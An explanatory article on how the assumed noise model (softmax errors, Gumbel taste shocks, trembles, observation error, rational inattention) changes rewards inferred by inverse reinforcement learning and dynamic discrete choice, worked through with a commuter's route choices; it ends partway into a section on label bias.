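# How the Choice of Noise Model Affects Reward Estimation from Agent Behaviour

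## Why does estimating a reward from behaviour require a model of noise?

Reward estimation means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each situation and action. Economists and computer scientists developed the subject separately. In econometrics it is called *dynamic discrete choice*, and it grew out of Daniel McFadden's work on single choices in the 1970s, which John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In machine learning it is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for good behaviour given a known reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find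 that they have converged on similar mathematics.

The typical data set is a log of decisions that records situations and actions but not rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert drivers. People do not always do what is best by their own standards, so some of the recorded actions depart from the best one. Estimating a reward therefore requires an assumption about how these departures arise, which is called the *noise model*.

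### A commuter as a Markov decision process

Suppose a commuter drives to work every morning. From home, the commuter can take side streets all the way or take the motorway to a junction. At the junction, the commuter can take either the bridge or the tunnel to work.

The usual formal description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (home, junction, work), a set of actions in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

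To compare actions one needs their long-run worth as well as their immediate reward. The *hard Q-value* of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then acting optimally, without noise, ever after:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Let each minute of driving cost one unit of reward, and let γ be 0.9. (Nobody discounts a motorway trip that steeply, but it keeps the discount visible in the arithmetic.)

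| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Hard Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Motorway | Junction | −10 | −10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −19 |
| Home | Side streets | Work | −20 | −20 |
| Junction | Bridge | Work | −10 | −10 |
| Junction | Tunnel | Work | −15 | −15 |

The best policy is motorway, then bridge. A wrong choice at home costs one unit and a wrong choice at the junction costs five.

### From behaviour back to reward

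The table goes from rewards to behaviour, but an estimator has to infer rewards from behaviour. To do that, it needs a *behavioural model*, which maps each possible reward function to the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes IRL as assuming a behavioural model and then inverting it.

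In practice the inversion usually goes through the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed choices under a candidate reward. If the data are state and action pairs $(s_1,a_1), \ldots, (s_n,a_n)$, and $\pi_R$ is the policy that the behavioural model assigns to $R$, then

$$L(R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The full probability of the data also includes the probabilities of moving between states, but when the road network is known, these are the same for every candidate reward and don't affect the comparison. A maximum-likelihood estimator picks the reward with the highest $L(R)$. A Bayesian estimator multiplies $L(R)$ by each reward's prior probability.

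Three terms describe how good an estimator is:

- *Bias* is the gap between the truth and the estimator's average result over many repetitions of the data collection.
- *Variance* is the spread of its results across those repetitions.
- *Consistency* means that its result approaches the truth as the data grow without limit.

### One slip under perfect optimality

In the simplest behavioural model, the agent always takes the action with the highest hard Q-value. As Rawat and Rust note, one action is almost always strictly best, so this model gives that action probability one and every other action probability zero.

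Over a hundred recorded mornings, the commuter takes the motorway 99 times and, distracted by a phone call, the side streets once. Under a noiseless model, the likelihood of the true reward is $1^{99} \times 0 = 0$. The other 99 mornings cannot offset that zero, and neither can a prior, however strongly it favours the true reward. Only rewards under which the two routes tie exactly have a nonzero likelihood. If the commuter settles ties by tossing a coin, that likelihood is $(1/2)^{100}$, roughly $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The analyst must therefore conclude that the commuter has no preference between the routes, despite having taken the motorway on 99 mornings out of a hundred.

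If the data include one wrong turn into the tunnel, assuming perfect optimality leaves only rewards that make every action tie. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under that reward, so it is always a solution to the inverse problem. In a task that never ends, the same is true of any constant reward. Perfect optimality is therefore a bad statistical model. No amount of data can rule out these uninformative rewards, yet a single mistake rules out the true reward, because the model gives that mistake zero probability. Rawat and Rust call this zero-probability problem "statistical degeneracy".

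Real commuters depart from the fastest route far more often than one morning in a hundred, though these departures may not be slips. For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents and compared each trip with the fastest available route. About 34% of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. Among commutes, which tend to be longer and offer more alternatives, 13.5% did. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* reports about 28% for another set of trips. Most of the departures in Zhu and Levinson's data added little time, though. About half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer.

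These drivers may be choosing optimally but want things other than speed. Zhu and Levinson mention children to drop off, a stop for coffee, and roads with other desirable features. A reward function that includes more than travel time does explain some of the departures from the fastest route. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared several reward functions on recorded trips. Travel time alone reproduced 40% of driving routes exactly in their test cities, and the best reward they fitted reproduced 50%. A worldwide version, which had 360 million parameters according to Rawat and Rust, also reproduced about 50%. Some of the remaining half may reflect preferences that nobody measured, and some may be error. The trip records don't distinguish the two, so separating them requires an assumption.

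The usual fix is a noise model that gives every action some probability. In *Boltzmann* (or softmax) choice, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where the *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. With β = 1, the commuter takes the side streets on 27% of mornings and, once at the junction, the tunnel on 0.7%. A slip now lowers the likelihood of the true reward without reducing it to zero, and a slip that loses little reward lowers it less than one that loses a lot. The formula doesn't specify whether the randomness lies in what the commuter values that morning or in how the commuter acts.

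### What unlimited data can determine

Even with a correct noise model, more than one reward fits the same behaviour. *Identification* is the question of what would remain unknown about the reward if the analyst had unlimited data and so knew the policy exactly.

Two kinds of change to a reward leave the optimal policy as it was. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. The other is *potential shaping*: pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state (zero for a terminal state such as work) and set

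$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any route, the term added when the agent enters a state cancels the one subtracted when it leaves, so after discounting only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so its choices don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other transformation is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the decision process.

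For the commuter, suppose Φ is −20 at the junction and zero elsewhere. The motorway stretch now has a reward of −28, the bridge +10, the tunnel +5, and the side streets still −20. The Q-value of the motorway is −28 + 0.9 × 10 = −19, as before, and the bridge is still worth five more than the tunnel. These rewards describe a commuter who loathes the motorway and enjoys the bridge, but the behaviour is the same as before, with or without noise.

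The two rewards can lead to different predictions when the roads change. Suppose a new ramp lets the motorway lead straight to work in the same ten minutes. Under the true reward, the motorway is now worth −10, against −20 for the side streets. Under the shaped reward it is worth −28, so the analyst wrongly predicts a switch to the side streets. Rawat and Rust state the general result that rewards that cannot be distinguished with any data from one environment may imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

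With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves one free number per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows this for agents with an entropy bonus, an added reward for randomness that also produces softmax choice. The commuter has four rewards and two choice probabilities, so two numbers are free, the potentials at home and at the junction. Cao and colleagues also show that if the analyst can observe agents with the same reward under suitably different discount rates or transition probabilities, the reward becomes unique up to a constant. Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong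 too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

The size of the set of indistinguishable rewards depends on the behavioural model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the set for the common models. A perfectly optimal policy is consistent with every reward under which the same actions are best, so in the example the motorway could be better than the side streets by one unit or by a thousand. A Boltzmann policy with a known β determines the reward except for potential shaping and, where the reward depends on the next state, changes that keep its expected value the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind to continuous states and actions for agents with an entropy bonus.

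Noisy behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour because, under Boltzmann choice, the frequency of a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best option. The odds of choosing the motorway over the side streets are $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their Q-values, so an analyst who knows β can solve for $d$. But this extra information depends on the assumed formula. If β is unknown, the analyst again cannot recover the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same policy.

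### Predicting behaviour and learning what the agent wants

How much the noise model matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where the goal is to reproduce an expert's behaviour, from preference elicitation, where the goal is to find out what the agent wants.

For imitation in a fixed environment, a wrong reward does no harm if it yields the right policy. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which one defines the reward in a softmax model as the logarithm of each observed choice probability. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but adds no information beyond the choice frequencies. Imitation does not require deciding which choices were mistakes, since a good imitation includes the mistakes at their usual rate.

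To learn what an agent wants, an analyst has to choose a noise model. Suppose a commuter takes the side streets on 10 mornings in 100 and the motorway on the rest, and the analyst counts a minute as one unit of reward. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, the motorway must be better by ln 9, or about 2.2 minutes. With β = 0.5, it must be better by about 4.4. If instead the commuter slips at a fixed rate however costly the error, the analyst can infer only that the motorway is better, not by how much. All three models can match the observed frequencies exactly. But if the city makes the side streets three minutes faster, they become the better route under β = 1, while the motorway remains better under β = 0.5. Observing more mornings would reduce the variance of each estimate but not the factor of two between them.

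The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point about AI systems meant to act on human preferences. He argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. To do better, the system needs an error model that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he writes. He grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

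Accurate prediction is also weak evidence that the estimated reward is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal but small errors about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately.

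They also ran a small simulation of procrastination, in which Alice had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it to the last one. One estimator assumed that she was optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigned a high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second estimator allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to the task being worth so little to her.

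## Where can noise enter an agent's behaviour?

The commuter has three routes home in the evening. The river road takes 18 minutes, the ring road 19 and the high street 20. If each minute saved relative to the slowest route is worth one unit of reward, their values are 2, 1 and 0. Every route ends at home, so there are no later decisions. The commuter took the river road on most of the logged evenings, but not all.

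Noise can enter in three places. What the commuter wants may change from evening to evening (preference noise). The commuter may always want the same thing but not always do it (action noise). Or the commuter may take the river road every time, and the log may be wrong. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) distinguishes models with a random utility and a deterministic choice rule (preference noise) from models with a fixed utility and a probabilistic choice rule (action noise).

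### Preference noise

The oldest formal version adds a random shock to the value of each option. On a given evening option $i$ is worth

$$u_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and the commuter takes the option with the largest $u_i$. The shock stands for anything that changes the option's worth that evening and that the observer can't see, such as an errand near the high street. The commuter does see it, and makes no error. As Rawat and Rust explain, the choice is deterministic for the agent and looks random only to someone who lacks part of the agent's information. The observer's probability for option $i$ is

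$$P_i = \Pr\big(\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_i < v_i - v_k \ \text{ for every } k \neq i\big),$$

which depends on the distribution of the shocks.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone chose the normal distribution in 1927. With two options and independent shocks of standard deviation σ, this gives

$$P_1 = F\left(\frac{v_1 - v_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians know this as the *probit* model. With three or more options there is no such simple formula, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, judged the computation impractical for more than four. The usual alternative is the *Gumbel* or extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

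$$\Pr(\varepsilon_i \le x) = \exp\big(-e^{-\beta x}\big).$$

A higher β means smaller shocks.

Instead of a separate shock for each option, the agent may draw a single taste that applies to all of them. Let $z_i$ list the attributes of option $i$, and let $w$ be the weights that the agent puts on those attributes, drawn afresh from a distribution $g$. Then

$$u_i = w \cdot z_i, \qquad P_i = \Pr_{w \sim g}\big(w \cdot z_i > w \cdot z_k \ \text{ for every } k \neq i\big).$$

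Say the river road charges a toll of £1 and the only alternative is the high street, which is free and two minutes slower. The commuter pays whenever a minute is worth more than 50p. If the value of a minute varies evenly between nothing and £1.50, that happens on two evenings in three. (Economists use the same device for choices under risk, where the random parameter is the agent's aversion to it.)

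A random taste cannot explain every choice. Without the toll, the high street is slower and has no advantage to make up for it, so no positive value of time would lead the commuter to take it. One recorded evening on the high street then has probability zero, the same problem that perfect optimality had. McFadden's survey describes a model that avoids this problem by combining random tastes with additive shocks.

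Once a model allows tastes to differ between people, it may need very little additional noise to explain their choices. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, reanalysed a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians chose between programmes to restore streams, forests and bird populations. Banzhaf gave each household its own fixed tastes and found the smallest additive errors that would make its choices consistent. No error was necessary for 97% of the choices, and the average error was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a conventional model of the same data. Because the method selects the smallest errors that fit, the true amount of noise could be larger.

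That result concerns differences between households, whereas the commuter's log covers one person over many evenings. McFadden points out that, with additive shocks, one person who draws a new utility function for each choice produces the same choice frequencies as a group of people with different, fixed utility functions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) therefore treats variation between people and variation within a person as separate sources of random choice. An analyst who pools many people's data may mistake differences in their preferences for noise.

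### Action noise

Under action noise the commuter prefers the river road every evening, by the same margin, and sometimes ends up elsewhere. In Boltzmann choice the probabilities are

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta v_k}},$$

so errors that cost more are rarer. One rationale is that precision takes effort. Imagine that the agent picks a probability $q_i$ for each option so as to maximise

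$$\sum_i q_i v_i + \frac{1}{\beta} H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all options are equally likely, so the second term rewards the agent for not controlling its choice too tightly. Kang gives a short proof that the best $q$ is exactly the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. The effort of keeping a hand steady is at least a recognisable burden, but it need not have this mathematical form.

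Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on the differences between values, so adding 100 to every option's value changes nothing. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, relaxes this by letting $P_i$ be proportional to $\varphi(v_i)$ for any increasing positive function φ. Boltzmann choice is the special case $\varphi(v) = e^{\beta v}$. Ke's example is a person who picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 90% of the time, but picks 101 over 100 only 60% of the time, perhaps because one unit seems to matter little when at least 100 is assured. Both gaps are one unit, but a Boltzmann estimator with a single β would estimate the first to be 5.4 times the second, because the log-odds of the two choices are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

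In a *tremble*, the size of the error doesn't matter at all. With probability τ the agent picks at random from the $n$ options, and otherwise it takes the best one:

$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ is best}] + \frac{\tau}{n}.$$

Some versions draw the random choice only from the inferior options. Rawat and Rust describe one, the ε-greedy rule, which programmers use to make a learning system try actions it currently rates as worse. This changes what τ means but leaves the inferior options equally likely. A trembling driver is as likely to turn onto a road that is an hour slower as onto one that is a minute slower. We can therefore identify the best option from how often each is chosen, but not how much better it is.

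### Errors in the observer's record

An observer may also misread behaviour that contains no noise. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the record will show $o$ with probability

$$\Pr(o) = \sum_a \Pr(o \mid a)\,\pi(a).$$

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, studied a robot that had to work out how another robot patrolled a hallway while staying out of its sight. The patroller knew its own position and action, but most of the time the observing robot could only hear it move and had to infer both from the loudness of the sound. Their estimator alternates between two steps. It computes the probability of each path from the current reward estimate and a model of how sound fades with distance, then refits the reward to the paths weighted by those probabilities.

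An analyst may not be able to tell from the frequencies alone that the record is at fault. Suppose the commuter takes the river road every evening, but the log assigns a fraction $m$ of trips to a route at random. The recorded frequencies are then identical to those of an accurately recorded commuter who trembles with τ = $m$. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs independent knowledge of the sensor, for example from a test drive along a known route.

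### Gumbel shocks and Boltzmann errors give the same choices

For a single decision, an agent with Gumbel shocks and an agent with Boltzmann errors have identical choice probabilities, even though the first always chooses the action it prefers and the second often doesn't.

To see why, set β = 1 and suppose that option $i$ turns out to be worth $x$ in total. Another option $k$ falls short of $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{v_k - x})$. The probability density of $u_i$ at $x$ is $e^{v_i - x}\exp(-e^{v_i - x})$. Multiplying that density by the probabilities for all the other options, and then adding up over every possible $x$, gives

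$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{v_i - x} \exp\big(-S e^{-x}\big)\,dx, \qquad S = \sum_k e^{v_k}.$$

Now substitute $t = e^{-x}$:

$$P_i = e^{v_i}\int_0^{\infty} e^{-St}\,dt = \frac{e^{v_i}}{S}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula. For any other β, multiplying all the values and shocks by β leaves every choice unchanged and makes the shocks standard Gumbel.

Several people contributed to this result. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a *choice axiom*, under which the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added. It implies that each option has a weight and the agent chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak proved that, for any such rule, some distribution of random utilities reproduces it, and Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found that Gumbel shocks do so. McFadden then turned the model into a practical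 statistical tool. In Access Magazine he recalls building on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

Gumbel shocks are essentially the only independent and identically distributed shocks that yield the Boltzmann formula for more than two options. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that menus of two and three options are enough to establish this, while with pairs alone other distributions also work. He also gave a reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, the chance of choosing coffee presumably shouldn't change. When every serving has its own independent shock, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. The best of ten Gumbel shocks has the same spread as a single one and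 is shifted upwards by the same amount for each drink, whereas the best of ten normal shocks varies less than a single one.

The formula does much worse when only one option has a near-copy. McFadden, who traces this criticism to the economist Gérard Debreu, gives the example of people who on average are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. If a second bicycle in another colour is added, one would expect half of them still to choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle, but Boltzmann choice with equal values gives each option a third. Fitted to the expected shares, a softmax estimator with β = 1 would put the pony's reward ln 2, or about 0.69, above each bicycle's, even though the pony ties with either bicycle in a pair. This error arises because the model assumes that the shocks are independent. Someone who prefers a pony to a red bicycle today almost certainly prefers it to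 a blue one too, and a random taste for animals over machines would capture that correlation.

When the Boltzmann formula fits a log of single decisions, we can't tell from the log whether the noise comes from taste shocks or errors in judgement. Ke points out that the choices are the same whether the $\varepsilon_i$ are taste shocks, which make the true utility of an option $v_i + \varepsilon_i$, or noise in the agent's judgement, which leaves it at $v_i$. Banzhaf proves, without assuming any particular distribution, that the mistakes of people with stable tastes can always be redescribed as the correct choices of people with idiosyncratic tastes.

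Response times can separate preference from noise under conditions where choices alone cannot, according to work by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cited in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026). Sequences of decisions can also help, because an agent's earlier choices may reflect what it expects of its later ones. Asking people to state valuations as well as make choices is less decisive. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the two using a model that allows for both differences in preferences and decision noise. Choices and stated valuations often conflict, which is called preference reversal. If the noise may vary with a person's preferences, the model can accommodate nearly all the published reversals. The model rules out some patterns if preferences and noise are assumed to be independent, but this is a further assumption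 about the noise.

### The three routes under each model

These are the probabilities for the river road, the ring road and the high street, with values 2, 1 and 0:

| Noise model | River road | Ring road | High street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel shocks, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Boltzmann errors, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Normal shocks with the same variance | 0.657 | 0.261 | 0.082 |
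| Tremble, τ = 0.5025 | 0.665 | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |
| Random but always positive value of time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing Gumbel shocks with normal ones hardly matters here. It would take thousands of evenings to notice the difference.

The tremble rate in the table makes the commuter take the best route exactly as often as under Boltzmann choice, but the errors now fall evenly on the other two routes. Suppose an analyst fits a softmax model with β = 1 to this commuter's log. The estimated difference between two routes is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies:

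$$\ln\frac{0.665}{0.1675} \approx 1.38, \qquad \ln\frac{0.1675}{0.1675} = 0.$$

Both true gaps are 1. The analyst overstates the advantage of the river road over the ring road and finds no difference between the ring road and the high street. The model still reproduces all three frequencies exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the log.

The analyst's error shows up when the available routes change. If the river road closes, the analyst predicts an even split between the remaining routes. But the ring road is now the trembling commuter's best option, and the commuter takes it on 75% of evenings.

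### Was the unusual choice a mistake?

Even when two noise models imply the same behaviour, the right response to that behaviour can be opposite under each. Suppose the commuter takes the high street one evening, although it is two minutes slower. Under preference noise, the high street was the best route for the commuter at that moment, so an assistant should respect the choice. Under action noise, the commuter lost two minutes by mistake and would have been glad of a correction, so the assistant should offer one.

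The stakes are easy to compute. With Gumbel shocks, shifted so that their average is zero, the route the commuter picks is worth on average

$$\ln\big(e^2 + e^1 + e^0\big) \approx 2.41.$$

A commuter whose route values vary from evening to evening gets about 2.41 units on average. This is more than the river road's average of 2 because the commuter leaves that road only when another route is worth more that evening. A commuter who makes Boltzmann errors averages 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1, or about 1.58. If an assistant took over and always drove the river road, which is worth 2 on average under either model, the first commuter would lose 0.41 units an evening and the second would gain 0.42. The log of past trips is the same in both cases, so the assistant's designer cannot tell from it whether the takeover would help or harm.

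Behaviour may also reflect a mix of real costs and mistakes. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses an analysis of default options by Goldin and Reck, who treat part of what keeps people from leaving a default as a real cost to them and the rest as a mistake. It also points out that describing people's errors with a random utility model does not restrict how well off they are unless something is known about how the errors are distributed.

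*Rational inattention* offers a third reading of softmax behaviour, in which the agent has stable wants and a steady hand but doesn't know exactly what each option is worth. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let the agent study the options before choosing. It can learn anything it likes, in any way, at a price of λ per unit by which it reduces its uncertainty, measured as entropy. The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

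$$P_i = \frac{e^{(v_i + \alpha_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_k e^{(v_k + \alpha_k)/\lambda}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ reflect how promising each option looked beforehand. If all the options looked alike, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ. Here β is higher when information is easier to get, so the same person could look more rational on a day when the traffic report is easy to find.

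If the options did not look alike to the agent beforehand, a plain softmax estimator recovers $v_i + \alpha_i$ and treats all of it as reward. A commuter who avoids the ring road because it used to be slow would appear to dislike it. Changing the available options can reveal the difference, at least in principle. A rationally inattentive agent ignores an option that it knows to be a duplicate, so adding a second bicycle does not make it less likely to choose the pony. Adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which Matějka and McKay note is impossible in any random utility model. Their theory covers a single decision, and Rawat and Rust observe that extending it to a sequence would require tracking how the agent's beliefs change as it learns.

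On this account, taking the high street on a given evening was reasonable given what the commuter had found out, even though it may have been slower than the alternative. An assistant could read out the current travel times and let the commuter choose the route.

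## When do noisy preferences and noisy actions give different reward estimates?

Taste shocks and Boltzmann errors can produce identical choice frequencies for a single decision. They usually don't in a sequence of decisions, because the value of an early choice depends on what the agent will do later, and the two kinds of noise affect that value differently.

Suppose the commuter can leave work by two roads. The bypass leads straight home and gives a reward of 1. The other road leads to a roundabout with three exits, each of which leads home and gives a reward of 0.8. There are no other rewards, there is no discounting, and β = 1.

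If the noise consists of errors, the roundabout road is worth 0.8, because every exit gives 0.8 and a wrong turn costs nothing. Boltzmann choice between the two roads gives

$$P(\text{roundabout}) = \frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{1} + e^{0.8}} \approx 0.45.$$

If the noise is taste shocks, the commuter gets a new shock for each of the three exits at the roundabout and takes whichever exit is best that evening. The best of three varying options is worth more on average than any one of them. With Gumbel shocks that average zero, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the roundabout road is worth 1.90 and the commuter takes it on 71% of evenings.

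### The soft Bellman equation

Rust's model of sequential choice extends this calculation to any number of steps. It adds a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to each action's reward $R(s,a)$, and the agent doesn't know future shocks. The model also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that each step has new shocks that are independent of earlier ones given the state.

Let $V(s)$ be the average worth of being in state $s$ before its shocks arrive. Apart from its current shock, an action is worth

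$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The agent takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so $V(s)$ is the average of that maximum. For β = 1, the probability that no action is worth more than $x$ is the product of the separate Gumbel probabilities:

$$\prod_a \exp\big(-e^{Q(s,a)-x}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. If the shocks average zero, that shift is $V(s)$. Substituting it into the equation for $Q$, and allowing any β, gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

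$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')}\Big].$$

The equation for hard Q-values has $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in place of the logarithm. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the logarithm of summed exponentials as a "soft" maximum. Kang notes that, for β = 1, the soft maximum is at least as large as the ordinary maximum and exceeds it by at most ln $k$, where $k$ is the number of actions. For other values of β, the limit is (ln $k$)/β. The excess reaches that limit when all the actions tie, as at the roundabout, and is close to zero when one action is far better than the rest.

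Economists and computer scientists often set β to 1 here, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. This only sets the units, whereas choosing soft values over hard ones is a claim about the agent.

### Maximum causal entropy and Bayesian IRL

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the same equation without any shocks. They suppose that an analyst knows the average totals of certain features in the demonstrations, such as minutes on the motorway or tolls paid, and wants a policy that reproduces those averages while assuming as little else as possible. The analyst therefore chooses the matching policy with the greatest *causal entropy*, which is the uncertainty about each action given what has happened so far, summed over all steps. This policy is softmax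 choice over soft Q-values, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

Kang proves that an agent with Gumbel shocks and an agent with an entropy bonus have the same Q-values, policy and distribution of recorded trajectories. Maximum causal entropy IRL therefore makes the same predictions as Rust's preference-noise model, although its usual justification isn't about preferences. Ziebart and colleagues show that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case error in predicting actions, given the feature averages, which is a good reason to use it for prediction. To interpret the fitted weights as what the agent wants, an analyst must also believe that the agent values future options as the soft Bellman equation implies.

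*Bayesian IRL* makes a different assumption. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions and update it using the likelihood

$$\Pr(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*$ is the hard Q-value and α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, so it plays the role of β. Departures from the best action are mistakes, and the expert evaluates each action as if no further mistakes would follow. Rawat and Rust regard the soft equation as the internally consistent one, since it takes the later randomness into account.

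Whether consistency is desirable here depends on the agent, and people may well plan without expecting to slip. Even an agent that expected its own slips would not follow the soft equation. Suppose the three exits are worth 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, so the hard value of reaching the roundabout is 0.8. Foreseeing Boltzmann errors there lowers the commuter's expected value to 0.38, since 42% of evenings end on a bad exit, while foreseeing taste shocks raises it to 1.35.

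Bayesian inference does not require hard values. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each model of the expert supplies a different likelihood function. An analyst can put soft Q-values into the same procedure.

### How the wrong assumption changes the estimate

In the earlier example with three exits of equal worth, suppose the analyst knows that the bypass is worth 1 and that β = 1. The log-odds of the two roads give the difference between their Q-values. The analyst then has to infer the worth of an exit from the Q-value of the roundabout road.

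| Source of the noise | Share taking the roundabout | Exit's worth, estimated with hard values | Exit's worth, estimated with soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shocks | 71% | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| Errors | 45% | 0.80 | −0.30 |

The true worth is 0.80 in both rows. An analyst who mistakes taste shocks for errors overstates it by ln 3 and concludes that each exit is better than the bypass, when on average each is worse. Mistaking errors for taste shocks understates it by the same amount. Both wrong estimates reproduce the observed shares exactly.

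The mistake becomes visible if roadworks close two of the exits. The commuter with taste shocks now takes the roundabout on 45% of evenings, but the analyst who assumed errors still predicts 71%. The commuter who makes errors stays at 45%, but the analyst who assumed taste shocks predicts 21%.

The gap can grow with the length of the task. If one road passed through ten such roundabouts and the other through none, their options would add 10 ln 3, or about 11 units, to the first road's soft value. Less noise shrinks the gap, since each roundabout contributes (ln 3)/β.

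The distinction does no harm when the extra value is the same in every state. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on five simulated helicopter flights, generated by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, so the data contained action noise while the estimator used soft values. The controller built from the estimated costs still performed at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when judged by the true costs. The dynamics were linear and the costs quadratic, so the soft maximum added the same constant to the value of every state and didn't affect any choice. The test shows the method tolerates noisy flying, but it could not have revealed an error like the one at the roundabout.

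### Label bias

Now suppose every exit is worth 1, the same as the bypass, so all four routes home have the same total reward. Under hard values, the commuter takes the bypass half the time and each of the other three routes one time in six. Under soft values, the commuter takes each route a quarter of the time.

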